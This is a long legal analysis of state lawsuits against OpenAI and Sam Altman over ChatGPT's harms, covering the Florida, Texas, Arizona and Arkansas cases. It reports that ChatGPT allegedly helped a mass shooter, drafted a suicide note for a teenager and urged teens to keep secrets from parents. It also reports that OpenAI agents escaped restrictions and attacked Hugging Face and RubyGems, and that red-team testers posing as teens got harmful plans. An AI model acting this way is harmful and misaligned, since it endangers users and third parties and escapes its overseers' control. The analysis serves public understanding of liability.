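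The harder problem is whether ChatGPT is a product at all. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Orlando, considered a suit against Character.AI by the mother of a 14-year-old who had killed himself. She let the product claims proceed only where they concerned the app's design, not the ideas expressed in its conversations. Her ruling does not bind a state judge in Highlands County, but the distinction is sensible and would split Florida's case. Missing age checks and a memory feature that is on by default are design matters. Bad advice about drugs looks more like content, although Florida can argue that a design that flatters users made such advice more likely.

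Unlike strict liability, the negligence counts require proof that OpenAI was careless. Florida claims damages suffered by "the State of Florida and its citizens" but gives no figure and identifies no expenses, such as hospital bills. A court may well ask whose losses the state is trying to recover, particularly as some of the families have filed their own lawsuits. Gross negligence would make punitive damages possible.

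Fraud is even harder to prove. Florida alleges that OpenAI knew "or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers, but a company that only should have known was careless rather than fraudulent. Florida also names no parent who relied on the statement about keeping teens safe.

The main obstacle to the nuisance count is a 2001 decision in which a Florida appeals court upheld the dismissal of Miami-Dade County's suit against gun manufacturers. The court thought the county was trying to regulate guns through the judiciary, and OpenAI can similarly argue that Florida is trying to regulate chatbots through the courts.

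### The university shooting and the death of Adam Raine

Phoenix Ikner is charged with the shooting at Florida State University on 17 April 2025, in which Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba died. Florida alleges that he asked ChatGPT how many victims would make him notorious and when the student union was busiest. Less than a day before the attack, he asked what would happen if there were a mass shooting at the university, and minutes beforehand ChatGPT explained how to operate his gun. Several of these details come from the suit that a victim's widow filed in federal court in May 2026.

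This evidence does little to support the deception count, because nobody suggests that OpenAI's marketing misled Ikner. It is more relevant to the negligence, product and nuisance counts, where Florida will have to prove that ChatGPT contributed to the deaths. OpenAI can respond that the opening hours of a student union and the workings of a common handgun are public information. Florida's best answer is to point to the sequence of questions, because a shop assistant who had heard all of them from one customer would have stopped helping him.

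The complaint's other university case is weaker. Florida alleges that the man accused of killing two University of South Florida graduate students in 2026 "plotted" their deaths with ChatGPT, but the questions the complaint describes, about disposing of bodies and altering a car's identification number, are about covering up a crime.

Adam Raine was a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August in San Francisco, and Florida quotes extensively from their complaint. ChatGPT allegedly told him that it "won't try to talk you out of your feelings", drafted a suicide note, and discouraged him from leaving a sign that his family might notice.

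Florida states that ChatGPT never refused to take part in these conversations. The complaint omits OpenAI's response to the parents' suit, in which the company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had circumvented its safeguards. Both accounts could be true, since a chatbot can recommend a crisis line and then carry on with the conversation. That might even help the design claim by showing that the system had detected the danger and continued anyway. But because Adam lived in California, Florida can use his death only as evidence of how the product behaved and cannot collect for it as an injury.

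According to Florida, Adam Raine and Sam Nelson both used GPT-4o. OpenAI removed that model from ChatGPT in February 2026, almost four months before Florida sued. The removal does not excuse past violations, but an injunction would govern future conduct, so Florida needs evidence that the newer models share the faults. Some evidence comes from a test *Mother Jones* published in May 2026, in which a reporter using a free account simulated planning a mass shooting and received weapons advice from ChatGPT.

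### The warnings inside OpenAI

Florida alleges that OpenAI moved GPT-4o's launch up to the day before a rival Google release and squeezed months of safety testing into a week. One employee recalled that the company planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". OpenAI had also promised 20% of its computing power to a team studying how to control AI systems that might turn against people. According to researchers, the team received 1% to 2%, mostly on old chips. Its head, Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

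The complaint also describes a board meeting in December 2022 at which Altman said a safety panel had approved features of the forthcoming GPT-4. When board members asked for proof, they learned that the panel had not approved some of those features.

These accounts, if witnesses confirm them, would be strong evidence that OpenAI's leaders tolerated risk. It is less clear that they are evidence about the risks at issue in this case, because Leike's team worked on the loss of human control over AI, and the staff who complained about GPT-4o's rushed testing were evaluating catastrophic dangers. Florida would need to show that more testing time would have revealed how the model would respond to a suicidal teenager, or that staff had warned about that too.

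Much of this material comes from an April 2026 *New Yorker* article based on more than a hundred interviews. Magazine quotations are usually not enough at trial, so Florida will need the people quoted to appear in person, or their sworn testimony. Former board members and executives already gave some of that testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Florida also devotes about eight pages to Altman's career, going back to Loopt, the location-sharing company he ran before OpenAI. Courts generally do not let a plaintiff use someone's past behaviour to prove that he behaved the same way later, so a jury may never hear most of this history.

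### The research on addiction and thinking skills

The addiction claim depends heavily on two studies. Namvarpour and colleagues (2026), at Drexel University, analysed 318 Reddit posts by teenagers and found descriptions of all six components of behavioural addiction, including withdrawal and relapse. But the teenagers were writing about Character.AI, not ChatGPT. The posts also came from people worried about their own use, so they cannot show how common the problem is.

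Fang and colleagues (2025) did study ChatGPT. They followed 981 adults for four weeks and found that those who used it most were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation and whether people typed or spoke, but participants chose how long to spend, so it is unclear whether heavy use made people lonely or lonely people used ChatGPT more. The study also helps Florida because OpenAI employees were among its authors, so the company can hardly deny that it knew of the association.

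On lost thinking skills, Florida relies first on the MIT essay experiment with 54 people. It emphasises that 83% of those using ChatGPT could not remember a passage they had just written. That was 15 of the 18 people in the ChatGPT group, in the first session. Other studies in the complaint measured different things:

- Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 office and professional workers, who reported thinking less critically when they trusted the AI more. Nobody tested their skills.
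- Stadler and colleagues (2024) found that students who researched a question with ChatGPT gave weaker reasons for their conclusions than students who used a search engine.
- Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave doctors AI advice containing deliberate errors, and their diagnoses got worse. This is evidence of misplaced trust rather than lost ability.

This research makes it fairly plausible that people put less effort into a task when a chatbot does part of it. It does not establish a lasting decline, let alone the kind "commonly associated with aging brains" that Florida invokes. This is a particular problem for the failure-to-warn count, since a company does not have to warn about a danger that science has not established.

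Florida has better evidence about harmful advice. In 2025 researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about risky behaviour. It typically gave a short warning and then produced a personalised plan for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury. The researchers tested the product and the behaviour at issue, but before OpenAI introduced parental controls and age prediction.

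### What Florida asked for

The June complaint asks for fairly conventional orders requiring OpenAI to stop the unlawful practices, warn users about the risks, and obtain verified parental consent before collecting data from children under 13. Parents could review what the company had collected and refuse further use of it. Florida also wants civil penalties, disgorgement, legal costs, and damages, including punitive and triple damages, though it cites no statute authorizing triple damages. It has asked for a jury trial.

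The complaint would not keep teenagers off ChatGPT or require approval for a new model. Florida asked for more in September, when it filed a motion that Rohrer (2026), in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, describes as part of the same case.

### What Texas kept and dropped

Texas reused whole sentences from Florida's complaint. Both states allege that OpenAI's success "has not been earned" and attribute it to deceit and the exploitation of users. Florida adds "(including Floridians)", and the passage Smalley quotes from the Texas petition has "(including Texans)" in the same place. The list of harms that follows, from mass shootings to addicted children, is almost identical. Texas updated the company's value from over $850 billion in June to over $1.4 trillion in October, and moved Altman's remark about the end of the world from page 48 of Florida's complaint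 to the top of its own petition.

Florida's list of ten unfair practices includes, in nearly the same words, all five deceptive practices that Bot Mutiny lists from the Texas petition. The Texas petition also repeats Florida's apparently mistaken figure of nine people killed at Tumbler Ridge.

The likely explanation is that Ashley Keller represents both states. The Florida complaint lists him and two colleagues from his firm among the state's lawyers. The firm had worked for Texas before. Keller Postman's *Florida Files First in the Nation Lawsuit Against OpenAI and Sam Altman* mentions that it secured Texas's facial recognition settlement with Meta. Lawyers often reuse their own drafts, and doing so is not improper. But the two complaints are not independent confirmation of each other, since they rely on many of the same news reports and private lawsuits.

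Texas left out the negligence, product liability, fraud and nuisance counts, and replaced the count about federal children's privacy rules with one under its own SCOPE Act. It has not publicly explained these choices, but there are possible legal reasons for them. Texas requires a plaintiff who alleges a design defect to prove that a safer alternative design existed, which Florida does not require. If Texas's courts accept the broad reading of the DTPA that Bracewell and Syed describe, the state can also seek large penalties without proving what caused each death.

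Texas's narrower case should be quicker to try, and OpenAI would have fewer reasons to demand victims' medical records. But Texas has given up its most direct route to compensation for injuries. It has also dropped the claims best suited to a dangerous design nobody lied about, while asking for more drastic changes to the product than Florida did in June.

### The criminal investigation

Florida is also investigating OpenAI for possible crimes, separately from the civil suit. The state's prosecutors opened the investigation in April 2026 after reviewing Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT. (The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, issued on 1 June, dates it to "last month", which would be May.)

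Florida law treats a person who helps with a crime as if he had committed it, but prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he intended the crime to happen. It is hard to see how they could prove that OpenAI intended a shooting, and Uthmeier may have seen the difficulty. On 8 September he said he would push for new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to WFSU's *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). The investigation was still under way that day, according to Rohrer's *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida* (2026). News outlets had reported no charges against OpenAI by early December.

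## Florida, September 2026: the request to stop new models

OpenAI's first reported move against the Florida suit was to remove it on 2 July from state court in Highlands County to the federal court in Fort Pierce, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. The case went to Judge Aileen Cannon, whom President Trump appointed in 2020 and who later dismissed the classified documents case against him, and stayed there until September. Less than three weeks after news of the case's return to state court, Florida asked a state judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside safeguards.

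### The detour through federal court

OpenAI relied on one of the ten counts, which concerns children's data and borrows its rules from the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). OpenAI argued that a court must interpret COPPA to decide this count, and that applying the act to "artificial intelligence research services" raises a new question. One federal claim would have been enough to move the whole case to federal court, because a court that can hear a federal claim can usually also hear state claims arising from the same facts.

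On 10 July Florida asked Cannon to send the case back to state court. It called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous" and accused the company of trying to delay the litigation, according to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026). WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) reports that Florida argued it had expressly disclaimed any federal claim and that COPPA supported only one of several theories under FDUTPA. Florida also wanted OpenAI to pay the legal costs of the removal, saying the company had no objectively reasonable basis for it.

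"Preposterous" is too strong, because the Supreme Court allows removal of a state claim that necessarily raises a disputed federal question, if the question matters to the federal system as a whole. Florida's point about several theories is true of its FDUTPA case overall, but the children's data count depends almost entirely on COPPA. The bigger obstacle for OpenAI was a 1986 Supreme Court decision about a morning sickness drug. The families argued that the manufacturer's breach of federal labelling law proved its negligence, and the Court held that this did not turn their state claim into a federal one.

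Cannon sided with Florida and sent the suit back to state court. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026), published on 10 September, gives two reasons for the ruling. The federal court had no jurisdiction over state consumer protection claims based on a violation of federal law, and "complete preemption" did not apply. That doctrine covers a few federal statutes, such as the one on employee benefit plans, that displace state law so thoroughly that courts treat state claims in the same area as federal claims. The ruling does not stop OpenAI from raising ordinary preemption as a defence in Highlands County. Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, reported that the claims against Altman went back too.

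### Why both sides cared about the court

Florida had already learned from its case against Meta that a federal claim can limit where a case is tried. It sued Meta under COPPA in a federal court in Florida, and Meta objected that this was the wrong place for that claim, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Meta's Motion to Dismiss* (2024). By then a federal panel had gathered social media cases nationwide before one judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland. Florida wanted its case back for trial, but she refused because COPPA generally requires a state to sue where the defendant is located, as Bloomberg Government's *Florida AG Unable to Shift Meta Child Privacy Case to Home Turf* reported. In the OpenAI case, Florida avoided that requirement by using COPPA's rules without suing under the act.

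In federal court, OpenAI could have sought the same kind of consolidation. With enough state suits in the federal system, the company could have asked for a single judge to manage them all before trial, perhaps in its home city of San Francisco. Federal judges also tend to be cautious about extending state law to new situations, and Florida's nuisance and product counts would require some extension. The jury matters less, because the Fort Pierce court also draws some of its jurors from Highlands County.

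The remand ruling helps the later suits only slightly. Other states can cite it if OpenAI tries the same argument against them, but it does not bind federal judges elsewhere. Texas, which sued six weeks later, left COPPA out of its counts and used its own children's statute, so OpenAI has less basis for removing the case to federal court.

The detour cost Florida about ten weeks. It probably will not cost more, because a company ordinarily cannot appeal a federal judge's decision to send a case back for lack of jurisdiction. (The oil companies in the Rhode Island case could appeal because they had also invoked a special statute for defendants acting under federal officers.)

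### The terms of the motion

Florida filed its motion for a temporary injunction in Highlands County on 28 September. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) has the fullest list of terms. The table pairs each term with the count in the June complaint that seems to support it best.

| What Florida wants | Closest count | What OpenAI is likely to dispute |
|---|---|---|
| No development of new models without independent safety guardrails | Public nuisance | Whether a suit about ChatGPT's users can reach models still in development |
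| No ChatGPT for minors in Florida | Unfair practices | Whether parental controls and age prediction are enough |
| No data collection from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards | Children's data | Whether the company knows which users are under 13 |
| No misrepresentation of ChatGPT's safety, reliability or accuracy | Deceptive practices | Which statements are false |
| An end to ChatGPT's human-like manner, including first-person language | Deceptive practices | Whether the word "I" misleads anyone |
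| An end to prolonging conversations to keep users engaged | Unfair practices | How a court would tell a helpful follow-up question from a manipulative one |

The order would bind Altman as well as the company, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

The first term is the most drastic request in any of the four states' cases described so far. Texas later asked for a review before OpenAI releases a model to Texans, while Florida wants to control development itself, wherever it happens. There is a reason to go that far, because the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face were still in testing, and a rule about releases would not have prevented it. But the order would also have a county judge in central Florida supervising research in San Francisco on models that Floridians might never use.

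### How the evidence fits the legal test

To get a temporary injunction from a Florida court, a plaintiff must show that it is substantially likely to win at trial, that irreparable harm is likely without the order, that there is no adequate remedy at law (roughly, that money awarded later would not be enough), and that the order would serve the public interest. The state's Supreme Court applied this test in 2021, when it ruled against a temporary injunction for a medical marijuana company that had not shown it was likely to win.

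**Likelihood of success.** Florida is more likely to win some parts of the order than others. The parts on false statements and children's data closely follow counts in the complaint and resemble what courts order in ordinary consumer cases. To support the ban on minors, Florida quotes researchers who tested ChatGPT's protections and first responded, "Oh my Lord, there are no guardrails" (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). That remark comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's 2025 test, before OpenAI introduced parental controls, so a judge deciding what the company must do now will want a newer test.

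The order on new models is harder to connect to the complaint. Florida's evidence for it is mainly incidents in which OpenAI's agents got around restrictions. Besides the Hugging Face attack, Stan lists an attack on the code-sharing service RubyGems, attempted hacks of US government websites, and access to a statistics portal of Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. OpenAI has acknowledged several such incidents, so Florida may not have to prove they happened, but it does have to show that they establish one of its ten counts. The complaint dates from 1 June, before the Hugging Face attack, and mostly concerns ChatGPT's effects on its users. Courts are reluctant to grant orders on matters outside the complaint, so Florida may have to amend it.

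Public nuisance is the best fit because an AI agent that breaks into other people's systems harms people who never used ChatGPT. Florida's nuisance statute also lets the attorney general request a temporary injunction. But legislators wrote it for buildings and other places that endanger the neighbourhood, and the 2001 ruling in the Miami-Dade gun case is also an obstacle.

Florida can fairly easily show irreparable harm for the terms about children, because nobody can reverse a suicide. Florida's appeals courts have also often presumed irreparable harm when a government asks for an injunction to enforce its own laws. OpenAI's best response is probably that Florida described the danger to children in June but did not ask for a temporary order until almost four months later. The removal explains much of that delay, though not the month before it.

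The agent incidents are more recent, and Florida was still adding material shortbefore it filed the motion. An Axios report of 26 September, two days before the filing, described tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour by models, which OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating. The number is less alarming than it sounds, because it covers everything from bypassed safeguards to agents prompting themselves. Walker and Lotz note that most of the incidents investigated so far had caused no known harm in the real world. Florida attributes the lack of a disaster to luck, writing that it is "only by the grace of the Almighty" that no OpenAI agent has yet compromised a water supply or shut down a power grid.

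OpenAI had also stopped some of the work that Florida wanted to restrict. Shortly before the motion, it announced that it would pause training its most capable models until it had added safeguards. *Florida AG asks court to prevent OpenAI from advancing its frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that it had also scrapped a new model. A company can use steps like these to argue that an order is unnecessary. That argument soon weakened, because the pause ended on 1 October, three days after Florida filed, according to OpenAI's own account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

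**No adequate remedy at law.** Civil penalties of $10,000 per violation would not repair the harm to a child or the damage from an attack on a power grid. Florida's case is weaker on the claims about reliability, because a subscriber who paid for a less accurate product than OpenAI promised can get the money back.

**Public interest.** Florida can point to the safety of children and the security of computer systems. But many Floridians use ChatGPT without trouble, including teenagers who would lose it altogether. An order on new models would also leave OpenAI's rivals free to keep releasing theirs. If the most capable models are dangerous regardless of who makes them, stopping one developer may reduce the danger only slightly, and could move customers and researchers to a company with worse safeguards.

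A judge can grant some parts of the motion and deny others. The orders on children's data and false statements look much easier to obtain than the one on new models.

### Catastrophic risk as evidence

Lawyers usually have to prove a danger that the defendant denies. Florida is in the odd position of quoting people at OpenAI who say that the danger is real. Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026), which reproduces part of an Ars Technica report, describes three pieces of this evidence:

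- Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, joined OpenAI's board in September. He said at the time that he saw "a meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".
- OpenAI's essay *An Alien Mind* supports enforced slowdowns in frontier AI development if they become necessary.
- An open letter from 1,300 employees of AI companies takes the same position.

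Florida concludes from this that OpenAI is "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man". The word "extinction" comes from Slashdot. The passages Slashdot reproduces are about losing control of AI and "laying waste to global civilization", which need not mean that everyone dies. Altman has gone further elsewhere. In 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the June complaint already quotes his 2015 remark about the end of the world.

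The rules of evidence generally let a plaintiff use a company's own statements against it. That should cover the essay and perhaps Christiano's comment, but not a letter signed by people across the industry, most of whom do not speak for OpenAI.

It is unclear how much the statements prove, because "meaningful" could mean 2% or 40%, and a court needs a likelihood of harm. American judges have been unreceptive to claims about the end of the world. In 2008 two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. They lost, and in 2010 an appeals court called the danger speculative. Florida's evidence is better than theirs, because the physicists who ran the collider thought it was safe.

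One way to reason about a small chance of an enormous loss comes from a 1986 opinion by Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge in Chicago. He suggested granting a temporary injunction if

P × H<sub>p</sub> > (1 − P) × H<sub>d</sub>

where P is the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial, H<sub>p</sub> is the harm to the plaintiff if the judge wrongly refuses the order, and H<sub>d</sub> is the harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it. Suppose that a halt would cost OpenAI $100 billion, that a catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion, and that the order would avert a one-in-a-thousand chance of one. H<sub>p</sub> is then $1 trillion, and Florida would need only about a 9% chance of winning. The numbers are invented, and small changes in them would reverse the answer. In any case Florida's courts do not follow Posner's formula. They require a substantial likelihood of success however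 large the possible harm, so the prospect of catastrophe cannot make up for a weak nuisance claim.

The statements also complicate Florida's deception count, because the state accuses OpenAI of hiding ChatGPT's dangers while relying on the company's public warnings about AI. Florida can reply that the warnings concern different dangers, and that a parent would learn nothing about bad advice on drugs from an essay about losing control of AI. That reply is reasonable, but it weakens the link between the consumer claims and the order on new models.

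### OpenAI's response

Florida called its request rare because the defendants "have publicly endorsed it" and had asked the government "to tie them to the mast". The phrase refers to the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them. In a video that Stan quotes, Uthmeier challenged Altman to show that he was serious about a slowdown by supporting the request.

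OpenAI did not accept the offer. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Walker and Lotz that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves", and that the company wanted to work with Florida and other states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". This is a real answer to the claim of endorsement, because a company can consistently want a rule that slows every developer and oppose an order that slows only itself. It is less convincing as a defence of the status quo, since no such industry-wide rule was in force.

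Florida did not ask for an emergency order (Walker and Lotz corrected their story on this point), so OpenAI would normally get a chance to respond before the judge decides. The latest reports on the motion date from 29 September, and by early December no news outlet had reported a ruling or a written response from OpenAI in court. Once the judge rules, either side can appeal without waiting for the trial.

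## Arizona, October 2026: consumer fraud claims filed alongside seven other states

Arizona sued OpenAI in Maricopa County Superior Court, in Phoenix, on 14 October 2026, sixteen days after Florida asked for a halt to new models. Seven other states sued the same day. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) compared the eight complaints and found that they share long identical passages. The main allegation in each is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful.

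Arizona Attorney General Kris Mayes presents the lawsuit as a deception case in *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, published by her office. The suit also alleges risks to minors, according to *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud* (Filips, 2026).

Arizona does not appear to have sued Altman. Reports on its case mention only OpenAI. Arkansas, whose complaint shares passages with Arizona's, sued eight OpenAI companies. *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026) mentions Altman as a defendant only in Florida's case. If Arizona did leave him out, it does not have to prove his personal role in each decision and probably gives up little money.

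### What the Consumer Fraud Act requires

The Arizona Consumer Fraud Act bans deceptive and unfair practices, misrepresentation, and the concealment of important facts in connection with the sale or advertisement of merchandise. Merchandise includes services, so a chatbot qualifies. If Arizona relies on a false statement, it must show only that OpenAI meant to make the statement, not that it meant to deceive anyone. A claim that OpenAI stayed silent about a danger is harder to prove, because the state must show that OpenAI intended people to rely on the omission.

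Arizona's courts judge a statement by its effect on a trusting audience. In a 1985 case about a mortgage lender, an appeals court asked whether the wording would mislead the least sophisticated reader. If so, technical accuracy was no defence. This test is easier for the state to meet than one based on an average consumer. The notice under the chat box that ChatGPT can make mistakes may be enough for an experienced adult, but a 13-year-old could easily think it refers to dates and sums, not advice on drugs.

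OpenAI can argue that the words "sale or advertisement" don't cover most use of ChatGPT, since most people use it without paying. Arizona can answer that OpenAI promotes the free version to win subscribers. Arizona sued Google in the same court in 2020 over its tracking of users' locations, in a case that also involved largely free services. A judge let most of the case go forward, and Google settled for $85 million in 2022, so no higher court decided how far the act covers a free service.

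### The statements at issue

Most of the statements the eight states call deceptive are assurances of safety, especially to parents. The states also object to the claim that ChatGPT is generally "trustworthy and reliable". They argue that OpenAI gave a false impression of safety in less obvious ways too, which Bernard and Hendrix list as its largely abandoned nonprofit status, its unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research, and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app. The suits differ in emphasis, so Arizona may not press all of these points equally.

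The age rating looks like the most useful of the three. A parent sees it in the app store while deciding whether a child may download the app, and it is a fairly specific claim about what the child will find there. The two numbers probably reflect Apple's 2025 revision of its rating categories, not a change of mind at OpenAI. OpenAI can reply that a rating describes the kind of material in an app and is not a guarantee that every conversation will go well.

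The computing pledge is a poor fit for a consumer case. A false statement matters under the act only if it could affect a consumer's decision, and hardly any parent chose ChatGPT because of the number of chips OpenAI gave one research team. The nonprofit history has the same weakness, although some people may have trusted OpenAI more because they thought it was a charity.

Like Florida, the states rely on whistleblowers and other insiders to prove that OpenAI knew about the dangers. They also point out that users can easily get around some of ChatGPT's guardrails.

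### Harms to teenagers and adults

Arizona alleges that ChatGPT draws personal details out of teenagers and sometimes discourages them from sharing the same details with parents, friends or the authorities, Levy reported. This may be the most important allegation in the case, because it undermines OpenAI's usual answer that parents must give permission and can supervise their children's accounts. Parents cannot respond to a danger that ChatGPT has advised their child to keep quiet about. The allegation also supports an unfairness claim, since parents could hardly have avoided the injury.

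Arizona still needs to show how often this happens. A few transcripts would prove that ChatGPT can behave this way, and the Raine family's lawsuit already describes one such case. But OpenAI could produce many more transcripts in which ChatGPT told a teenager to talk to an adult. A court deciding whether to order a redesign would want to know which response is typical in conversations about self-harm.

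The states allege that ChatGPT harmed adults by giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging delusions, helping with violence, and causing financial harm, for example through poor tax advice. The tax allegation is minor next to the deaths, but it may be easier to prove. A tax question usually has a right answer, a person who followed bad advice can show how much money she lost, and the error contradicts a claim of reliability. Harm from delusions is harder to prove because OpenAI will argue that the person was already ill. The states connect the delusions to ChatGPT's flattery and imitation of human emotion, which they say OpenAI used to increase engagement and build dependence.

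The states also cite OpenAI's admissions about the July attack on Hugging Face. Iowa brings a separate count over the testing of AI agents. The incident is less direct evidence in a consumer fraud case like Arizona's, because nothing OpenAI told consumers harmed Hugging Face. It would matter more if Arizona found that OpenAI had assured the public its agents were under control.

### What Arizona could recover

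The eight states want changes to ChatGPT, stronger protections for users, civil penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026) also lists the deletion of user data and fines of up to $50,000 per violation. The $50,000 figure must come from another state's law, because Arizona's act caps civil penalties at $10,000 per willful violation. A violation is willful if the company should have known that its conduct was of the kind the act forbids.

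The states also want OpenAI to give up its profits from child users, according to NewsTalk 1320 KWHN's *Eight States File Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). There may be no such profits, because many children use the free version and OpenAI has spent more than it earned for most of its history. Arizona can get around this because its act lets a court order disgorgement of gross receipts as well as profits. The state would have to work out which subscriptions belonged to children, and OpenAI's weak age checks would make that difficult for both sides.

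### Eight complaints with the same lawyers

The eight states coordinated their filings and share counsel, which explains the identical passages. Private firms have built a business on such cases. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes one that represents Kentucky in its chatbot case and previously helped lead the opioid and social media litigation. The eight complaints do not independently confirm one another because, as with Florida and Texas, their drafting was shared.

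| State | Court | In the county of the state capital? | Reported addition to the shared claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Maricopa County Superior Court | Yes | Teenagers discouraged from confiding in parents |
| Arkansas | Faulkner County Circuit Court | No | Children's privacy statute |
| Idaho | Ada County District Court | Yes | None reported |
| Iowa | Polk County District Court | Yes | Separate count on testing AI agents |
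| Kansas | Shawnee County District Court | Yes | None reported |
| Montana | Lewis and Clark County District Court | Yes | Claim under state privacy law |
| Nebraska | Buffalo County District Court | No | None reported |
| West Virginia | Mason County Circuit Court | No | None reported |

Iowa was the most visible organiser. Opsahl (2026) reported in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, announced the litigation at the Iowa Capitol with her counterparts from Kansas, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bird quoted a recent interview in which Altman said the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. "We refuse to accept that," she said. Altman's remark is awkward for a company accused of promising safety, although a jury might also hear it as an unusually frank warning.

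Mayes was the only Democrat among the eight attorneys general. Xinhua called the effort bipartisan, while Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) described a "notable partisan cast". Party does not explain much, since Platformer also reported that 42 states led by New York were investigating OpenAI, and a group that large must include many Republicans. Elections may have influenced the timing more, as six of the eight states, including Arizona and Iowa, were electing attorneys general on 3 November.

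### Why the states sued separately

The eight states sued OpenAI under state law, each in its own courts, about five weeks after news that Judge Cannon had sent Florida's case back to state court. An attorney general enforces their own state's law, and an Arizona judge would not ordinarily try Iowa's claim for penalties. States that want a joint trial therefore usually go to federal court, which requires a federal claim. The states that sued Meta together had one under the children's privacy act.

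Staying in state court also prevents OpenAI from having the cases gathered before one judge, because the federal panel that combined the social media cases has no power over state courts. California's courts were able to combine many of the private suits against OpenAI because those were all filed in California, but no court can do the same for suits in Arizona and Kansas. If OpenAI wins in Topeka, it still has to persuade a judge in Phoenix, and each attorney general can settle on their own terms. Separate suits also let each state choose a favourable court. Three of the eight filed outside the county of their capital, although none has publicly explained why.

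A drawback of this arrangement for the public is that several judges may hear the same witnesses on the same questions and reach different answers. OpenAI could comply with some conflicting orders, for example by checking ages one way in Arizona and another way in Idaho. But it could not test a model in one state only, so if one judge restricted testing and seven refused to, the restriction would in practice apply everywhere.

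The 42-state investigation follows a more common pattern. According to theinnovationattorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, one attorney general normally leads, the others pool what they learn, and a single subpoena produces evidence for all of them. OpenAI received that subpoena in June and promised to respond "constructively" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). The eight states that sued in October moved faster but may have had less evidence from inside OpenAI for their complaints. Iowa's petition, for example, cites the private lawsuits over teenagers' deaths. The states can demand OpenAI's documents once their own cases are under way.

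The number of private cases is also growing. In the same week, four more people or families sued OpenAI in San Francisco, and a mother and her two children brought a proposed class action in federal court over children's data. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026) unofficially counted about 80 injury and state suits against OpenAI.

### Arkansas asks for more

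Arkansas's 73-page complaint extends the shared text. It relies on the state's Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act as well as its Deceptive Trade Practices Act, and alleges that OpenAI collects children's data without proper age checks and keeps it too long.

Arkansas's privacy act resembles the federal one but also protects teenagers up to 16. This helps Arkansas with Florida's problem of proving that OpenAI knows which users are under 13. OpenAI's age prediction tool looks for users under 18, so it comes closer to identifying the people Arkansas law protects, though it cannot distinguish a 16-year-old from a 17-year-old. But the act took effect on 1 July 2026, three and a half months before the suit, so the count does not cover data that OpenAI collected in ChatGPT's first three and a half years.

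Arkansas is asking for $10,000 per violation, another $10,000 for each violation that hurt an older or disabled person, repayment to users, and damages. It also wants the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work. Models that can improve themselves would be banned until OpenAI shows that they will act in line with human values.

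The request about testing has a clearer basis than Florida's September motion in one respect. Florida filed its complaint before the Hugging Face attack and later tried to add the danger from agents, but Arkansas included the escaped agents from the start, so OpenAI cannot object that they fall outside the case. The attack also happened during a security test, which makes testing a sensible thing to regulate.

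But developers also use tests to find out whether a model is dangerous. Stopping all tests could prevent OpenAI from learning that its safeguards fail, and the monitors could hardly confirm that safeguards work without testing them on a model. A narrower order would make more sense. It could, for instance, forbid tests of agents with access to outside systems until the monitors had checked the barriers around the agents.

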